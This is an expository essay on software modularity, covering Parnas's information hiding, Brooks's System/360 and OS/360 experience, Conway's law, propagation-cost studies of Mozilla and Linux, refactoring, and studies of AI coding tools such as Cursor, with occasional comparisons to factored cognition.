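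The students in the class project could write their modules separately because one person had already chosen the modules and their interfaces, so the project is better evidence about writing modules than about choosing them. Software can also do the writing. In *Modular System Synthesis*, Park, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had a program write a ticket-selling application in three layers, in which the tickets used a queue and the queue used two stacks. While writing the top layer, the program could use only equations about queues, such as the rule that a queue grows by one when somebody joins it. It never had to search through the details of the stacks, so the problem did not grow with each new layer. The program also worked out the equations from the finished code of the layer below, but its users still chose the three layers and the operations each one offered.

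### What the abstraction theorem guarantees

Parnas could test only 25 combinations of his students' modules, and testing cannot cover every program that might use an interface. The computer scientist John Reynolds proved a theorem that covers all such programs. He introduced it in 1983 with a fable, which *A fable* (Zeilberger, 2013) reproduces in his memory.

At a certain university, professors can lose their jobs only for saying something false in class. Two of them teach complex numbers, written x + yi with i² = −1. Professor Descartes defines a complex number as a pair (x, y). Professor Bessel defines it as a distance from zero and an angle, (r, θ), treating angles that differ by a multiple of 2π as the same. Each explains addition, multiplication and other operations. After the first class the registrar accidentally swaps their students, yet neither professor ever says anything false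 by the other's definitions.

For example, both professors can safely say that i² = −1. Descartes defines i as (0, 1), and his rule for multiplication gives (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), which is −1 under his definition. Bessel defines i as (1, π/2) and multiplies distances and adds angles, so i² is (1, π), which is −1 under his. But if Descartes told Bessel's students that the second component of i is 1, he would be wrong by the definition they learned, which makes it π/2. Krishnaswami and Dreyer (2013) explain in *Internalizing Relational Parametricity in the Extensional Calculus of Constructions* that the professors avoid such errors because after the first class they prove everything from the operations and never from the coordinates.

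Philip Wadler's *Theorems for free* (1989) states the abstraction theorem in one line: "terms evaluated in related environments yield related values." To apply it, one first defines which values in the two implementations correspond, then checks that every operation in the interface turns corresponding inputs into corresponding outputs. Here (x, y) corresponds to (r, θ) when x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. The theorem extends this property to every program that uses only the interface, because such a program combines the operations in a few standard ways, such as applying a function to a value or making a pair, and each of these preserves the correspondence. If the final result is of an ordinary type, such as a real number or a yes or no, corresponding results are equal, so the user gets the same answer from both implementations.

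Schaefer, He and New (2026), in *Logical Relations on Display*, give a computer-checked proof for a very small interface. The interface has a starting value, a "flip" operation and a "read" operation that returns yes or no. One implementation stores yes or no, starts at yes, and reverses the value at each flip. The other stores a whole number, starts at 0, adds 1 at each flip, and reads as yes if the number is even. "Yes" in the first corresponds to the even numbers in the second, and "no" to the odd ones. The starting values correspond, flipping two corresponding values gives two that still correspond, and corresponding values read the same. For example, both implementations read as no after three flips.

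The guarantee applies only to results whose type does not mention the hidden type. Two flips return the first implementation to its starting value but leave the second at 2. Users can't detect this difference, but only because the interface gives them no way to compare hidden values. Students do compare complex numbers, so both professors had to define equality in the first class.

The language must also prevent users from going around the interface. *Theorems for free* shows how much this depends on types, using a function that picks the odd numbers out of a list. Applying it to 1, 2, 3 and then adding one to each result gives 2, 4, but adding one first gives 3. Reversing the list and adding one to each element gives the same answer in either order, because reversal depends only on the positions of the elements. The paper's theorem guarantees this for any function that has to work for lists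 of every type, since such a function can't test whether an element is odd. The guarantee can fail in the many practical languages that let a program inspect the type of its data as it runs.

Reynolds's own argument needed repair because he had set it in a model made of ordinary sets. Bainbridge and colleagues (1990) recount in *Functorial polymorphism* that such a model turned out to be impossible. In Reynolds's language a function can work for every type, including its own, and ordinary sets do not allow this circularity. Logicians have since found models that work, and Krishnaswami and Dreyer built one for a richer language. Schaefer's example avoids the problem because its language has no such functions.

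### Speed and unforeseen changes

The theorem covers results but not speed. In Parnas's second design, comparing two letters takes at least four function calls if the shifter keeps no table, because reading each letter takes a call to the shifter, which then calls line storage. Parnas conceded that the design would usually be slower if every function were an ordinary subroutine. He proposed a tool that would copy the code of small functions into the places that use them, as compilers now do routinely.

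A bigger problem with speed came from the interfaces. Every module treats the text as strings of characters, so sorting means repeatedly comparing words letter by letter. Parnas later realized that it would be much faster to sort the individual words once and replace them with numbers. For example, birds, fishing, of, prey, sea and wild become 1 to 6, so "birds of prey" becomes 1 3 4 and "birds wild" becomes 1 6. Sorting the numbers gives the same index. But nobody can make this change within one module, because the other modules also rely on getting characters. He wrote that in thirty years only one person had noticed this flaw in his standard example of information hiding.

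By the time of the 1972 paper, Parnas had already found another place where his design, which had only six modules, put too much into an interface. The shifter's interface fixes the order of the shifts, although users need only a complete list without repeats and a way to find the original line. This rules out a shifter that produces the shifts in alphabetical order, which would leave the alphabetizer with nothing to sort.

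Parnas also found it hard to predict what would change. He admitted that he had sometimes used modules to hide facts that turned out to have fundamental reasons for staying the same. Designers also take for granted things that do change, such as the length of a telephone number or a German postcode. Parnas concluded that intuition is not enough, so designers have to study a whole class of applications to see what varies.

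The criterion is also easier to explain than to use. Parnas's students would hear the principle and a warning against dividing a program by its flowchart, then divide one that way an hour later. Fred Brooks, who had managed IBM's System/360 project, at first thought that programmers should see the details of one another's work. Parnas never agreed, but he found that programmers need to know the reasons for a division. At some firms nobody had explained the design to the maintenance programmers, who undid good decisions because they saw no point in them. When Parnas explained the advantages of one such structure, his listener said it was too bad they had changed it.

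### Concerns that cut across modules

Some changes affect many modules however one divides the program. Kell's lecture *Modularity* gives the example of a program that evaluates and prints arithmetic formulas made of numbers, sums, products and negations. Each of the two operations needs code for each of the four kinds of formula, which makes eight small pieces. If each operation is a module, a programmer can add a third operation without changing the others, but a new kind of formula means changing every module. If each kind of formula is a module, the reverse is true. Programmers call this the expression problem. Keeping all eight pieces separate lets a programmer add operations and kinds of formula freely, but it scatters related code.

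A simpler example is logging how long each module of the index program takes. Aspect-oriented programming lets a programmer write the logging code once, instead of adding a few lines to all six modules. The programmer also writes a rule for where the code belongs, such as "before every call to this function", and a tool inserts it in all those places. The modules don't have to be written with logging in mind. Kell warns that such rules can refer to any internal detail of the program, so they give up some information hiding. If a logging rule mentions a private routine in the line storage module, renaming that routine can stop the logging from working even though no interface has changed.

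## IBM's System/360 and the case for a single architect

Parnas's examples were small: one programmer could write his index program, and his class project had twenty students. A few years earlier, IBM had tried something similar on a much larger scale with System/360, a family of computers. About ten people worked out what the machines would do, and more than a thousand then worked on the operating system, OS/360. The hardware project went well, but the software was late and expensive. Frederick Brooks managed both projects and spent much of his later career explaining why they turned out differently.

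### One architecture, nine machines

Before System/360, IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs, so customers who outgrew a machine often had to rewrite their software. At the end of 1961 an internal task group recommended a single compatible family, which IBM announced as System/360 in April 1964.

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) uses "architecture" to mean the complete description of what a system's user sees, which makes it a kind of interface. System/360 had one architecture and about nine models, which worked quite differently inside.

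The ideas in the architecture manual came from about ten people, but only Gerrit Blaauw and Andris Padegs wrote it. Writing a definition requires many decisions too small to debate, and Brooks wanted them made consistently. Every week the architects met for half a day with representatives of the engineers, programmers and market planners. Anyone could propose a change. The group tried to invent several solutions, and if people still disagreed, the chief architect decided. Once a year a larger group met for two weeks to work through about 200 leftover complaints.

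A group can produce an architecture in half-day sessions, but Brooks thought the meetings worked partly because the same people came every week for months and didn't need to be brought up to date. The nodes of an HCH tree would need a new briefing every time.

The manual also listed behavior that IBM did not guarantee, such as cases where two models might give different results. Such a list matters because users come to rely on whatever a machine does. When IBM made System/360 imitate its older 1401 computer, the engineers found that programmers had used 30 side effects of supposedly invalid operations, and the imitation had to include them. These accidents of the 1401's construction had in effect become part of its interface.

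### Ten architects or 150 programmers

Brooks had to choose who would write the specifications for OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise have little to do, and he promised to finish on time with the architects coordinating. The architecture manager predicted that the larger group would also be three months late and would do much worse work. Brooks chose the larger group, and the prediction proved correct. He estimated that the lack of coherence added a year to debugging.

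OS/360 took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

This is one decision, judged by the man who regretted it, and nobody knows what the ten architects would have produced. The hardware architects had advantages besides their small number. They had enough time, and several models were under construction at once. If one machine disagreed with the manual, it was cheaper to correct that machine than to change the manual and all the other machines.

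Brooks gives another reason for OS/360's faults. It was the second operating system for most of its designers, and he thought people add to their second system every embellishment they left out of the first. For example, OS/360 permanently reserved 26 bytes of scarce memory to handle December 31 in leap years. A small team of architects might have done the same on their second system.

### Why adding people can slow a project

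Brooks criticized measuring work in "man-months" because people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need to coordinate. Ten architects form 45 pairs, while 150 programmers form 11,175.

Suppose a job needs 100 person-months of work, and each pair of workers also uses up half a person-month in keeping their parts consistent. If n people share all this labor equally, the number of months they take is

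T = 100/n + (n − 1)/4

Ten people need 12.25 months and twenty need 9.75, but forty need 12.25 again. A good interface reduces the number of pairs who need to consult each other, because people who rely on the same published rules have less to ask one another.

New workers also need training. This is the basis of what he called Brooks's Law, which Brooks admitted was an oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people work on the project that month, and seven person-months remain at the end of it.

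By that arithmetic, the five of them would finish after another 1.4 months, or 4.4 months from the start. The original three would have needed five months, so the new people would have helped. But Brooks says the project ends up just as late as before, because the team must also divide the work again and test it for longer. That extra work would have to take another three person-months, and he gives no figure for it.

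Later studies support a weaker version of Brooks's law. In the anniversary edition of his book, Brooks (1995) reports that Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick modeled a medium-sized project and found that adding people always made it more costly but did not always delay it. Another researcher described a real project that fell behind, doubled its staff and met its original deadline.

Extra people seem able to shorten a schedule only so far. Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects and found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the labor in person-months. For 1,000 person-months, that is 25 months with an average of 40 people. Hardly any projects finished in less than three-quarters of the cheapest schedule, however many people they had.

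### Conceptual integrity and the surgical team

Brooks argued that a system should have conceptual integrity, meaning that it reflects one consistent set of design ideas. He considered this the most important thing in system design, even if it meant leaving out good features that don't fit. A single user has to keep the system in mind, so he concluded that its design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

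Brooks says that fresh concepts often come from implementers or users, but he argues that the architect should decide which ones go in. He also says that implementers still have creative work, because finding a fast and cheap way to build a given architecture takes as much invention as specifying it.

A few good people would take too long to build a large system, though. Brooks calculated that even a team of ten, each 49 times as productive as the builders of OS/360, would need ten years to build it. One remedy was to separate architecture from implementation, so that many people could build what a few had specified. The other was the programmer Harlan Mills's "surgical team" of ten, in which the "surgeon" personally designs, writes and tests the program. A "copilot" knows all the code and argues about the design, and the other eight include an editor, a tester and someone who builds tools.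 With 200 people organized this way, only the 20 surgeons have to coordinate their designs, which reduces the number of pairs who must agree from 19,900 to 190. Brooks cites one small trial of the surgical team, which had excellent results.

The surgeon delegates a lot of work but does not divide the design, whereas a node in a factored-cognition tree would have to delegate parts of the thinking. Brooks later described an arrangement closer to such a tree. When a product is too big for one architect, a master architect divides it where the connections are fewest and simplest, and gives each part its own architect, who can divide it again. The master architect still has to understand the whole product well enough to find those places.

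### Brooks's reversal on information hiding

The OS/360 managers decided that every programmer should see all the project's technical documents. Each got a copy of a "workbook", which was about five feet thick within six months. Programmers received about 150 replacement pages a day, and filing them took a significant part of the working day. The managers then switched to microfiche.

The policy of showing everyone everything was the opposite of Parnas's. Brooks granted in 1975 that precise interfaces were good design but called depending on perfect ones a "recipe for disaster." If an interface is wrong or incomplete, someone who can see both sides of it may notice.

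Twenty years later Brooks wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He now considered information hiding the only way to raise the level of software design, because it lets programmers assemble large, tested pieces instead of writing individual statements. He still thought that hiding what a module does could lead to bugs, and that either hiding the details or sharing them could end in disaster. He changed his mind because modules with hidden details survive change better and people can reuse them.

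### Design rules and the dependencies behind them

In *Design Rules* (2000), Baldwin and Clark treat System/360 as the computer industry's turning point. The architecture supplied the design rules, and the processors, disk drives and printers were hidden modules.

A design rule replaces designers' dependence on each other with dependence on the rule. Suppose the designer of a disk drive needs to know what signals the processor will send, and the designer of the processor needs to know what signals the drive expects. They have to work together until they settle the signals. If somebody fixes the signals first, both designers can follow that rule and work separately.

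To design two parts of a computer separately, one must know that the signals between them are the only connection that matters. Baldwin and Clark map such dependencies with a design structure matrix. Each decision gets a row and a column, and a mark in a cell shows that one decision depends on another. After suitable sorting, modules appear as dense blocks along the diagonal, and marks outside the blocks show what the design rules must settle. Filling in the matrix usually means asking the people who do each job whose information they need. That requires a working process or a detailed design, so it cannot be the first step in inventing a new kind of machine. IBM's designers had years of experience with earlier computers. Designers who miss a dependency tend to discover it in testing.

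Once the rules existed, people could use them without that experience. Baldwin told The Innovation Show, a podcast, that a design rule lets people who took no part in the original design make things compatible with it. The rules that made IBM's own work easier to divide also let competitors do some of it. They soon sold disk drives and other devices that plugged into System/360 at the points IBM had designed for its own equipment. They did not need IBM's permission or have to know how its processors worked inside. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and about 80 percent of them made modules instead of whole computers.

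### What several attempts are worth

Baldwin and Clark argue that modularity is valuable because it lets designers keep the best version of each part. Imagine two teams that each design a computer with four modules, and score each module by how much better it is than the one it would replace:

| | Processor | Memory | Disk | Printer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
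| Second team | −2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best of each | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The same design work gives the buyer an improvement of 2 if the modules work only with others from the same team, and 10 if they are interchangeable.

Suppose that the value of a new system, compared with the old one, follows a bell curve centered on zero. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Baldwin and Clark write Q(k) for the expected value of the best of k parallel attempts. If designers keep the old system when no attempt is better, Q(1) is about 0.40 standard deviations, Q(2) is 0.68 and Q(10) is 1.54.

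Now divide the system into n equal modules whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole. Variances add, so each module has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The best of k attempts at one module is worth Q(k)/√n on average, and n modules together are worth √n × Q(k):

| Attempts at each part | Whole system | 4 modules | 25 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 3.41 |
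| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 7.69 |

If a module takes 1/n of the work of a whole system, all three columns in each row use the same amount of design work. One new attempt at each of 25 modules is worth more than the best of ten complete systems and takes a tenth of the work.

One has to subtract the cost of creating the architecture and testing the modules from these gains. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Baldwin and Clark also account for a module's visibility. A new instruction set would force engineers and programmers to change almost everything, whereas a new disk drive affects nobody else. The calculation also fills a gap in Parnas's argument. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues complain that information hiding stresses ease of change without connecting it properly to value. In the option model, hiding a design decision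 is worthwhile when somebody is likely to improve on it later.

The model assumes that the values of separate modules add up. This suits disk drives, but Brooks would have rejected it for anything the user sees, because ten excellent commands from ten designers can make a system that nobody can learn. The model also assumes that a division into modules is already available at some price. It explains why finding an architecture can be worth a great deal, but not how many people can work on finding it together.

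### Committees and systems without an architect

System/360 is some evidence for having one person who can settle disagreements and one or two who write everything down. It is weak evidence for having a single inventor, since about ten people supplied the ideas. Reims Cathedral, Brooks's favorite example, had one original planner, but eight generations of builders kept its design coherent by giving up some of their own ideas.

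Other systems succeeded with much less central control. The usual example is Linux, which thousands of volunteers have extended. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), Brooks himself reports enthusiastically on Microsoft, where feature teams of 30 to 40 people decided what to build and when to ship it, and on small IBM teams that controlled their own schedules and methods. Team members said their managers had given up somewhat less power than this suggests.

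These teams may still have had a common architecture. According to Brooks, Microsoft programmers combined their work every night and stopped everything if the combined program failed, so they found incompatible changes within a day. Apple achieved consistency even among companies it did not control by putting the code for menus and windows into the Macintosh's permanent memory, where outside programmers found it easier to use than to write their own. People can keep to a design without an architect watching them if following it is the easiest thing to do, although in Apple's case someone at the company had already designed the menus.

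### Software concepts and code written by AI

Brooks's claim is hard to test because he never defined conceptual integrity precisely. In *Software Conceptual Integrity*, Exman (2018) divides it into two phases, choosing a system's concepts and arranging them in modules. For the second phase, he uses a matrix that shows which part of a program provides which function. In his example of a cash machine, one block of the matrix contains the accounts and what people do with them, while the touch screen and the security unit are each separate. Linear algebra can find these blocks once the matrix exists, but someone must first decide that "account" and "security unit" are the right concepts to use, and Exman's theory of that phase is much less developed.

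The computer scientist Daniel Jackson has tried to make concepts themselves modular. For him, a concept is a unit of behavior that users recognize and that has its own purpose, such as a password, a comment or an upvote. A programmer can write the comment concept without knowing whether people will comment on news articles or on shoes. In *What You See Is What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) connect concepts only through short rules called synchronizations. For example, a rule might delete a post's comments when someone deletes the post, without the post and comment concepts mentioning each other.

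They tested the method on RealWorld, a standard blogging application that programmers have written more than a hundred times to compare software tools. They built one version by hand, then had a language model write another. For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a brief prompt and then code from that specification, without seeing the other concepts. Almost all of these steps worked the first time.

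The synchronizations took several rounds. The model worked from the concepts' specifications without seeing their code, and test runs showed that rules were missing. The benchmark's tests did not check that only a comment's author can delete it, an omission Meng and Jackson found through their own tests. This kind of rule involves both the comment and the user's identity, so a worker who looks at one concept at a time has no reason to think of it.

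People also made some of the conceptual decisions. When Meng and Jackson asked for a password concept, the model added a way to reset forgotten passwords. They thought this belonged elsewhere, removed it from the specification, and got working code on the next attempt. The model also did not have to invent the concept, because thousands of existing programs use passwords.

In a few conventional versions of the application, Meng and Jackson found that programmers had often broken their own design rules. Code for articles accessed user data directly, and the feature for marking favorites was split between the article code and the user code. They have not yet made a systematic comparison. Their design also hides less than Parnas's would. Synchronizations can read an abstract form of any concept's stored data, because designers cannot foresee every query an application will need. If a designer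 later changes that form, the synchronizations that read it may have to change too.

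## Team structure and redesign in Mozilla and Linux

Brooks wanted a system's design to come from one person, or from a few who agree. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, the programmer Melvin Conway (1968) argued that a system's design copies the structure of the organization that produces it. He described a research company that assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

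### Conway's law

His general argument starts from a diagram of a system, with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that communicate. If two parts communicate, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, so the groups must have communicated too. Groups whose parts don't communicate had nothing to negotiate. The diagram of the system therefore matches a diagram of the organization, except that one group may have designed several parts.

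Harvard Business Review rejected the paper because Conway had not proved his thesis. The argument does have a gap, since the firms that sold disk drives for System/360 never had to negotiate with IBM, which had already fixed the interface. Conway conceded in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation.

He also made a point about timing that matters more for factored cognition. A manager can't hand out tasks until somebody has a rough idea of what the parts will be. Each assignment then rules out designs that would need contact between people who no longer talk. The first design is almost never the best, so Conway wanted organizations to stay small and flexible enough to change. By his argument, an HCH tree whose workers can't talk to one another directly would favor designs in which two branches connect only through the node where they split.

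Researchers now use the term "mirroring hypothesis" for the general claim that a product's structure comes to match the structure of the organization that makes it. The cause could run either way. A company may divide a product along the lines of its departments, or it may put people in the same department because their parts of the product depend on each other.

### How far a change can spread

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how modular a product is. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) uses one to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Both were open source, so anyone could read, copy and change the code. But volunteers had built most of Linux, starting from a small program that Linus Torvalds posted online in 1991. The browser had been written by employees of one company, Netscape, before Netscape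 published the code in 1998.

The measure uses a design structure matrix, the kind of table in which Baldwin and Clark recorded dependencies between design decisions. Here each row and column stands for a source file, and software can fill in the table. One file depends directly on another if it calls a function defined in that other file.

Take a program with four files. The window file calls the text file to lay out words, and the text file calls the fonts file to get the shapes of letters. The printer file also calls the fonts file. A change to the fonts file could therefore affect the window file, although the window file never calls it directly. Counting each file as dependent on itself gives this table:

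| This file depends on: | window | text | fonts | printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **window** | itself | directly | indirectly | no |
| **text** | no | itself | directly | no |
| **fonts** | no | no | itself | no |
| **printer** | no | no | directly | itself |

For a large program, a computer finds the indirect dependencies by matrix multiplication. If M has a 1 for each direct call and a 0 elsewhere, the nonzero cells of M² mark chains of two calls, those of M³ mark chains of three, and so on. The propagation cost is the share of cells that contain a direct or indirect dependency. In the example it is 8 of 16, or 50 percent, so a change to a file chosen at random could affect half of the files on average.

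Now suppose somebody makes the fonts file call the window file to get the screen's sharpness. The window, text and fonts files then all depend on one another, and the printer file depends on all three. This one extra call raises the propagation cost to 13 out of 16, or 81 percent. To fix this, the window file can pass the sharpness as a number whenever it requests text. The fonts file then no longer needs to call anything, and the printer file can pass a different number.

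This measure omits data that files share without calling each other. In Parnas's first design for his index program, the modules communicate through tables in memory and only master control calls the others. If each module is one file, 9 of the 25 cells contain a dependency, so the propagation cost is 36 percent. In his second design, the modules call one another's functions, and the propagation cost is 18 out of 36, or 50 percent. The design that needed sixteen rewrites therefore scores better than the one that needed five. The measure also counts a call that relies on a stable interface the same as one that relies on a detail likely to change.

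### The redesign of Mozilla

When Netscape published the browser's code, its propagation cost was about 17 percent, roughly three times that of a version of Linux of similar size. Outside programmers found the code too complex and didn't want to work on it. A team at Netscape then redesigned it. By December 1998, less than nine months after publication, the propagation cost was below 3 percent, lower than that of Linux.

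The team members worked for one company and could talk easily, so Conway's law would predict a tightly connected design. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) count the redesign as one of four cases in which a close-knit team inside a firm deliberately produced something more modular than the team's own organization. The others were Black & Decker's power tools, Sony's Walkman, and a software platform whose developers had to isolate some code because of a license dispute. In each case the firm made modularity a top priority.

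People could clearly ask for this redesign in advance: "Make it possible to change one file without understanding hundreds of others." The propagation cost offers a rough check on the result. The team still had to decide where the new boundaries should go, but it could look up the dependencies in the old program.

The redesign also did not finish the product. Mozilla 1.0 came out only in June 2002.

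### Five matched pairs

Mozilla and Linux do different jobs, and a browser might be harder to divide than an operating system. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) therefore compared pairs of programs that do the same job, one from a large open project and the other from a company or a small, close team. Few companies would share their code, so for some pairs the researchers used the first public version of a program that had begun as a commercial product.

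| Type of program | Open project | Propagation cost | Company or small team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux (larger version) | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
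| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open project had the lower figure for every type of program, by a factor of two to six. If it had an even chance of having the lower figure for each type, this result would occur one time in 32.

Gnumeric has slightly more direct calls than StarCalc, relative to its size, but less than half the propagation cost, so the number of direct calls does not explain the gap. As in the four-file example, a few calls in the wrong places can connect almost everything. These connections are hard to see from inside a company. MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular.

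Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost among the open projects, and it was the least open in practice. One person made almost 40 percent of the recorded changes, and four people made about 70 percent. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost is below 1 percent, the busiest contributor made less than 7 percent of the changes. This fits the mirroring hypothesis, but the design may have shaped the team rather than the other way around. Gnumeric had more than 50 contributors in its early years and later only 10 to 15, perhaps because newcomers had to understand too much of the program before they could change anything.

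The same problem affects the whole comparison, because the sample includes only open projects that became large and successful. If volunteers join projects whose code is already easy to divide, the successful ones will be modular even if working apart does nothing to make code modular. Some of the open projects also started later than their commercial rivals and could have learned from them. Linux and Solaris are a better test in this respect, because they were developed at about the same time and both drew on the older Unix system. Even so, the study shows only that distributed development is associated with modular code, and doesn't establish why.

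### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring in industries from aircraft to banking, with software the most common. Of these, 68 asked whether the ties between people matched the dependencies in their work:

| Subject of the studies | Number | Supported mirroring | Partly supported it | Did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
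| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Mirroring is therefore common in firms but far from a law, and most studies of open projects found something else.

Open projects had the more modular program in every matched pair, yet ten of the 18 studies of open projects did not support mirroring. The matched pairs compared the structure of programs, whereas many of the 18 studies looked at who worked on what. In four of the ten, core developers contributed to many modules instead of staying inside one. In another five, temporary groups worked closely together in short bursts. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools make this possible. If everyone can see the current code and test a change immediately, people can coordinate through the program itself, with fewer of the meetings and reporting lines that firms depend on. Factored cognition has a comparable option in the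 stronger form of HCH, where workers share a written memory.

The other 74 studies examined how well mirrored and unmirrored organizations performed. Of the 64 studies of firms, 21 found mirrored organizations doing well and 10 found unmirrored ones doing badly, but 13 found unmirrored organizations doing well. Many of these unmirrored organizations had built long-term relationships with other firms that let them solve technical problems together.

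All ten failures had the same cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. The firms divided the work before they understood which parts depended on each other, and then had to deal with the dependencies they had missed as they appeared. Ford, for instance, moved quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s to hand the design and testing of whole sections of a car to its suppliers, and failed. Hyundai took longer to find and resolve the dependencies, and its attempt seemed to be succeeding.

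Mirroring can also keep a firm from adapting. In five cases, a company organized around an existing product could not respond when someone changed how its parts fit together. Established makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, had departments and habits that matched the old arrangement and failed to see the advantages of a new one. Conway had noticed something similar in compilers, where the big advances came when university teams and then independent software firms entered a field that computer manufacturers had dominated.

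Some firms avoid the trap by learning about more of the product than they build. For example, a company that assembles an aircraft engine from other firms' parts needs engineers who understand those parts. All 20 studies of such firms found good performance, but researchers often choose successful firms, so failures may be missing from the sample. This evidence supports Brooks's early worry about hiding too much information.

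### Planning first or refactoring

Mozilla's redesign bears on an old argument among programmers about whether to settle a system's structure at the start or let it emerge. The best-known advocates of letting it emerge are Kent Beck, who developed extreme programming, and Martin Fowler, who wrote *Refactoring* (1999). They advise programmers to build the simplest thing that meets today's needs and to keep improving its structure as those needs change.

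Fowler's opening example is a program for a video rental shop, in which one long function works out what a customer owes and prints a statement. Fowler finds the boundary between calculating and printing only when the shop asks for the statement as a web page too. A programmer could copy the function and change the printing, but would then have to update the prices in two places. Fowler instead moves the calculation into its own function in small steps, running tests after each one to check that the printed statement hasn't changed. He then writes the web version, which uses the same calculation.

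The argument rests on how badly people, including Parnas, predict change. If prediction is that hard, much of the work of preparing for change is wasted. Tests make it easier to wait and reorganize later, because they quickly reveal when a reorganization has broken something.

Mozilla is good evidence that late restructuring can work even on a large program. The ten cases of premature modularization also support Beck and Fowler, since those firms fixed their boundaries too early. But none of these cases compares teams that fixed boundaries early with similar teams that restructured later, and Mozilla's redesign was one big project, not the small daily steps that Beck and Fowler recommend.

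An open project needs some structure before many volunteers join, because people who have never met can't easily contribute to a program until it has parts they can work on separately. MacCormack and colleagues consider Torvalds's first design choices critical to Linux's early success, although twenty years later other people had written 95 percent of the code. Mozilla also supports the case for early architecture, because it failed to attract outside programmers until a small team had reorganized it.

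Modular structure also tends to break down if nobody protects it. According to Colfer and Baldwin, the modules that firms plan very often merge into one large connected system, because colleagues who can talk to each other find it easy to take shortcuts across module boundaries.

Whether an interface can be redesigned later depends largely on who uses it. Netscape's team had all of the browser's code, so when it moved a boundary it could correct the files on both sides. IBM could not do that with System/360 once outsiders' programs and disk drives depended on it. Refactoring suits boundaries that one team controls, and early planning matters most for those that outsiders will build on. A team can use the time before it publishes its interfaces to find out what they should be.

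The size of the steps matters for factored cognition. Once Fowler has decided to separate the calculation from the printing, a worker with fifteen minutes could make any one of his changes and use the tests to check that it was safe. But that decision requires understanding the whole function, which is easy in his small video shop example, while Mozilla's redesign required understanding the whole browser.

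### AI coding tools

AI coding tools now let people add code much faster, which makes deciding when to reorganize it more urgent. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied Cursor, a code editor in which a language model can change many files, run commands and test its own work. They matched 806 open-source projects that had added instructions for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

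They then compared how the two groups changed. For instance, if complexity rose by 50 percent in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 10 percent in the others, the researchers would attribute the extra rise to Cursor. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor, and their records before adoption were consistent with that.

Projects added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after the second. Warnings from a program that looks for likely faults rose by 30 percent, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 percent, and both increases lasted. The amount of duplicated code did not clearly change.

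Much of the increase came from having more code. After controlling more closely for the size of each project, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but the code was still about 9 percent more complex than in comparable projects.

Complexity also slowed later work. In the paper's model, the amount of code added in the following month varies with complexity raised to the power −0.718, so doubling the complexity multiplies that amount by 2^(−0.718), or about 0.61, a fall of 39 percent. (The paper reports 64.5 percent, but that is the increase from halving the complexity.) This gives some support to the belief, which Fowler has called only a hypothesis, that well-structured code speeds up later work enough to make up for the effort of structuring it.

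But complexity can't be the main reason the early gain disappeared. By the same formula, a 42 percent rise in complexity would reduce new code by about 22 percent, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues suggest that many programmers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. The projects did continue to produce more code in months when people were still editing their instructions for Cursor.

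The study provides little evidence about modules. Its complexity measure reflects how hard the code is to read and does not count dependencies between files, so the propagation cost of these projects could have risen or fallen. It also covers the tools of 2024 and 2025, which programmers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Some of the matched projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time.

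Other research from the period looked at single tasks. He and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which software projects accepted 84 percent of 567 changes proposed by Claude Code, another AI coding tool. Reviewers can approve each change on its merits while the program as a whole becomes harder to work on, because nobody reviewing a single change is responsible for checking the whole program. He and colleagues recommend giving someone that job, for example by stopping to refactor whenever a project's complexity passes a set limit. They also suggest that the tools should propose refactoring, and produce less new code until somebody has done it.

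## Ninety years of revising Dirichlet's theorem on primes

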